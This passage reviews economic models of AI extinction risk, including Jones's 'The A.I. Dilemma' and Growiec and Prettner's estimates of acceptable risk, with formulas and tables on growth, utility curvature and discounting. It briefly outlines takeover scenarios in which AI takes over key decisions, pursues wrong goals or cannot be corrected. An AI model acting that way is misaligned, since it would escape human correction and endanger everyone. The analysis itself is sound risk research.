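Current spending is not encouraging either. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on preventing existential catastrophes in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably a great underestimate, since it leaves out what people give up because of safety regulations.

They also argue that if the danger never passes, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration can't make it more likely. But acceleration can make catastrophe come sooner. At a constant risk of 1% per doubling, a civilisation lasts about 100 doublings on average. That is 2,000 years if the economy doubles every 20 years, and a little over eight years if it doubles every month.

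Growiec and Prettner model a danger that keeps growing. In one scenario, an AI that runs the economy ignores the side effects of growth, and the yearly hazard is ε times the logarithm of consumption. Starting from a minimal level of consumption, humanity survives for an average of

√(π / (2εg)) years

where g is the growth rate. If ε is 0.0001, that is about 720 years at 3% growth and 230 years at 30%. The faster economy goes through 99 doublings in that time and the slower one only 31. Faster growth therefore shortens humanity's life in years and lengthens it in doublings.

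### How much risk people would accept

People can decide how much risk they would accept without knowing how much they face. A patient may agree to an operation as long as the risk of death is below 5%, but that limit isn't evidence of how many of the surgeon's patients die. Economists have calculated acceptable levels of extinction risk, and readers can easily mistake these for estimates of the danger.

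Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) considers a society that can use AI to make consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones says he made up the 1% figure. Americans seem to value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, or roughly $250,000. In the model, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

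How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling.

With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. With γ at 3, they should accept a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should never start using the AI, for any of these values of γ.

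Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk worth taking for a permanent change.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

*The largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting in Jones's model.*

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption adds little to well-being. If today's well-being is 6, the ceiling is 7. Reaching it would justify a risk of up to one in seven if consumption would otherwise stay the same. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the largest justifiable risk is one in fourteen.

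Longer lives matter much more, because they have no such ceiling. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, and people might reasonably risk some years of life to gain others. This is the least convincing part of the calculation, because Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and they have a good reason to, because if only 10% of people died, the survivors could still have descendants.

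Growiec and Prettner allow for danger that arrives later. They write the probability of doom as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that good goals later go wrong and nobody can correct them. For example, the AI might discover how to produce what people consume while using up the oxygen they need, or it might stop working after people had forgotten how to live without it. If all four chances are 50%, the probability of doom is 19%. Growiec and Prettner decline to estimate the real figure, since published guesses range from zero to nearly 100%.

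They ask instead how much immediate risk would be worth taking for growth of 30% a year. Their answers are far lower than Jones's when γ is above 1, mostly because of the level of consumption they start from. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is barely worth living. They may have entered consumption in dollars. At that level, people are already so close to the ceiling on utility that growth would add almost nothing to their welfare.

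| γ | Their limit on immediate risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

*Growiec and Prettner's limits at a 3% discount rate, recalculated with Jones's value of life.*

The correction weakens the claim that people should tolerate almost no risk, but the broader conclusion that the world invests too little in AI safety holds up better. The heads of leading AI companies have put the probability of doom at around 10 to 25%. That range is above the corrected limit when γ is 2 and overlaps with it when γ is 1.5.

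Because of discounting, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept even certain extinction in exchange for fast growth, provided the extinction came late enough. With γ at 1.5, it would have to come at least 196 years later. With Jones's value of life, the wait falls to about 63 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, well-being a century from now counts for only a twentieth as much as well-being today, so the planner gives up most of the future for little in return.

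These limits apply to a single gamble, but a society facing several transitions would have to decide each time. If γ is 2 and each fast era makes people about a thousand times richer, the highest extinction risk they should accept for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% at the first transition to about 0.007% at the second, and keeps falling by the same factor. The sum of these risks is finite, so a society that could refuse any larger gamble would have a good chance of surviving. If γ is 1, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption, however rich people already are, and a society that kept accepting such gambles would soon go extinct.

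People grow more cautious in this way only if each of them becomes richer, but most of Hanson's ems would stay close to subsistence. Jones's model implies that poor people should accept larger gambles than rich people, so most ems might be no more cautious at the next transition than at the last.
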